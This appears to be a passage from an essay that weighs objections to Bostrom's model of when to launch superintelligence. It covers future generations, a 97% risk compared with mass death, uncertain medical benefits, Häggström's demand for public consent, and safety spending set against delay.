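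Bostrom thinks the effects of love within families roughly cancel. An old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers. That is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but grandchildren who haven't been born have no wishes yet to balance hers. The argument also leaves out the wish that humanity should survive, which Bostrom thinks belongs in an analysis that includes future generations.

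Even a modest wish of this kind changes the result. One reader of the paper suggested a case in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, they could wait almost 11 years to launch instead of eight months, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. This calculation uses Bostrom's exaggerated death rate, so in reality they could wait even longer for the same sacrifice.

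When critics objected to his narrow focus, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't claim the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible, more complicated view, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments tend to act on an even narrower view, doing little for people who might live thousands of years from now and not much for foreigners alive today.

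Bostrom is probably right about how governments behave. But a government can care much less about future people than about its own citizens and still care whether there are any future people. His model gives no weight to whether future people exist, and at a 20% risk of extinction, even a little weight would matter a great deal.

### A 97% risk and 97% of people

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. A reader asked what we should think of a technology that would definitely kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Most people would consider using it monstrous, but using it is better under the simple model than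 not using it, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42.

The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse than the certain killing, which would leave 3% of people, about 250 million, to rebuild. The gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should therefore prefer the killing to the gamble, and anyone who rejects the killing should reject the gamble too.

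Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would be higher, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how benefits are distributed and how people value extra years, though he considers some of these factors later. He also suggested that killing people chosen at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, but it leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which will trouble anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

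The reply about equality distinguishes the two cases, since nobody is left worse off than anyone else if everyone dies. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, because launching a system that may well kill everyone is also an action. The reader also pointed out that launching can still be optimal at high risk in the more detailed versions of the model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best launch date in Bostrom's basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32%. A weaker form of the objection, about a technology that would certainly kill a third of humanity, therefore remains even if the 97% figure is rejected.

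### The medical benefits

The model assumes that a successful launch quickly gives everyone a very long life. But treatments might not work, or might take decades to reach most people, or the owners of the technology might keep them for themselves. These doubts change the answer less than one might expect. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of extending life to 1,400 years and a 90% chance of not extending it at all. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and launching still beats never launching if the risk of extinction is below 77%. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points, which is not much less than before.

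A small chance of a very long life can therefore dominate the calculation. Some readers asked why Bostrom stopped at 1,400 years, since people with backup copies of their minds might live for a million. A one-in-10,000 chance of that, with no other benefit, would add 100 years to life expectancy and justify a launch with a 71% risk of extinction. Launching on that basis would be fanaticism on behalf of present people. Someone who rejects fanaticism when a longtermist appeals to 10^52 future lives should reject it here too. Bostrom's own figures don't depend on fanaticism if superintelligence has a good chance of ending ageing.

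People can also avoid the conclusion if they think very long lives add little value. Bostrom considers the idea that a life is complete after about 70 years. On that view the best launch date is much later, because old people have little to gain and young people have a normal lifespan to lose. He rejects the idea because he thinks old age seems less worth extending only because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the patients were not considering whether to live to 1,000.

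Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. If death rates fell sharply before the launch, fewer people would die waiting for a safer system. Bostrom shows that this would lengthen the best pause, from 1.3 to 6.3 years in one scenario with a starting risk of 50%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall in death rates is, which several readers considered a serious gap. He answered that research on ageing has made slow progress and that freezing bodies for later revival faces large social obstacles. He acknowledged that AI short of superintelligence might speed up work on ageing, and said this was another reason to pause as late as possible.

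Bostrom's model has no outcome worse than immediate death, and adding a worse one would lower the risks worth taking. Some readers feared, for example, that a few people might use superintelligence to rule or torment everyone else. Bostrom also mentions that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of failure tolerable.

### Häggström on consent

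In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk, treats the paper as an argument for racing towards superintelligence and finds that position abhorrent. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a *motte-and-bailey*, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers will remember the comparison with surgery, while Bostrom can tell critics that he only worked out what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if there may be no time to publish the rest.

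He is right that the disclaimers are easier to forget than the slogans. But he says that the model sometimes favours launching immediately at a 95% risk without explaining that this happens only when waiting would make the system little or no safer. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by even 10% of its current level each year, the best delay is over 15 years.

Häggström's main objection is about who decides whether to take the risk. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom could say that people would choose differently if they understood the benefits, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a 95% risk of death on people for their own good. He thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum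 before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

Requiring consent doesn't settle what people should consent to. A long delay also denies dying people their chance of a cure without their consent. Their deaths are terrible but would have happened without AI too, whereas a launch that kills everyone would take decades of ordinary life from people who were never asked. Someone who thinks imposing a new danger is worse than withholding a benefit will therefore demand a larger gain before launching than Bostrom does.

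### Paying for safety and delaying AI

The possibility of very long lives makes delay more harmful, but it also makes safety research more valuable. If a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 years, an AI catastrophe would take 1,400 years from each person instead of 40. Research that makes the launch safer without postponing it protects those years and costs only money. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, which count only ordinary lives, a $10 billion programme is worth its cost to the United States if it lowers extinction risk by 1 in 117,000. If AI would end most deaths, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about 1 in 130 to be worthwhile, roughly 900 times as much. Someone who counts only present people can therefore consistently want much more spending on safety and oppose a long pause.

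The astronomical-value argument gives a different answer about delay. If there will be 10^14 future lives, 62 million deaths during a year of waiting count for as much as a one-in-1.6-million chance of extinction, so they hardly affect the decision, and delay is right whenever it lowers the total risk. But other dangers continue during the wait. On Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together carry about a 0.03% chance of existential catastrophe each year. If superintelligence would remove those dangers, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.03 percentage points, about a twenty-fifth of the reduction required when only present people count.

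A longtermist can support the 2026 calls to slow AI development even if a slowdown would make AI only slightly safer. But someone who counts only present people and expects AI to end most deaths needs evidence that each year of delay would reduce the risk by most of a percentage point. A reduction that large is most plausible during a short pause to test a finished system.
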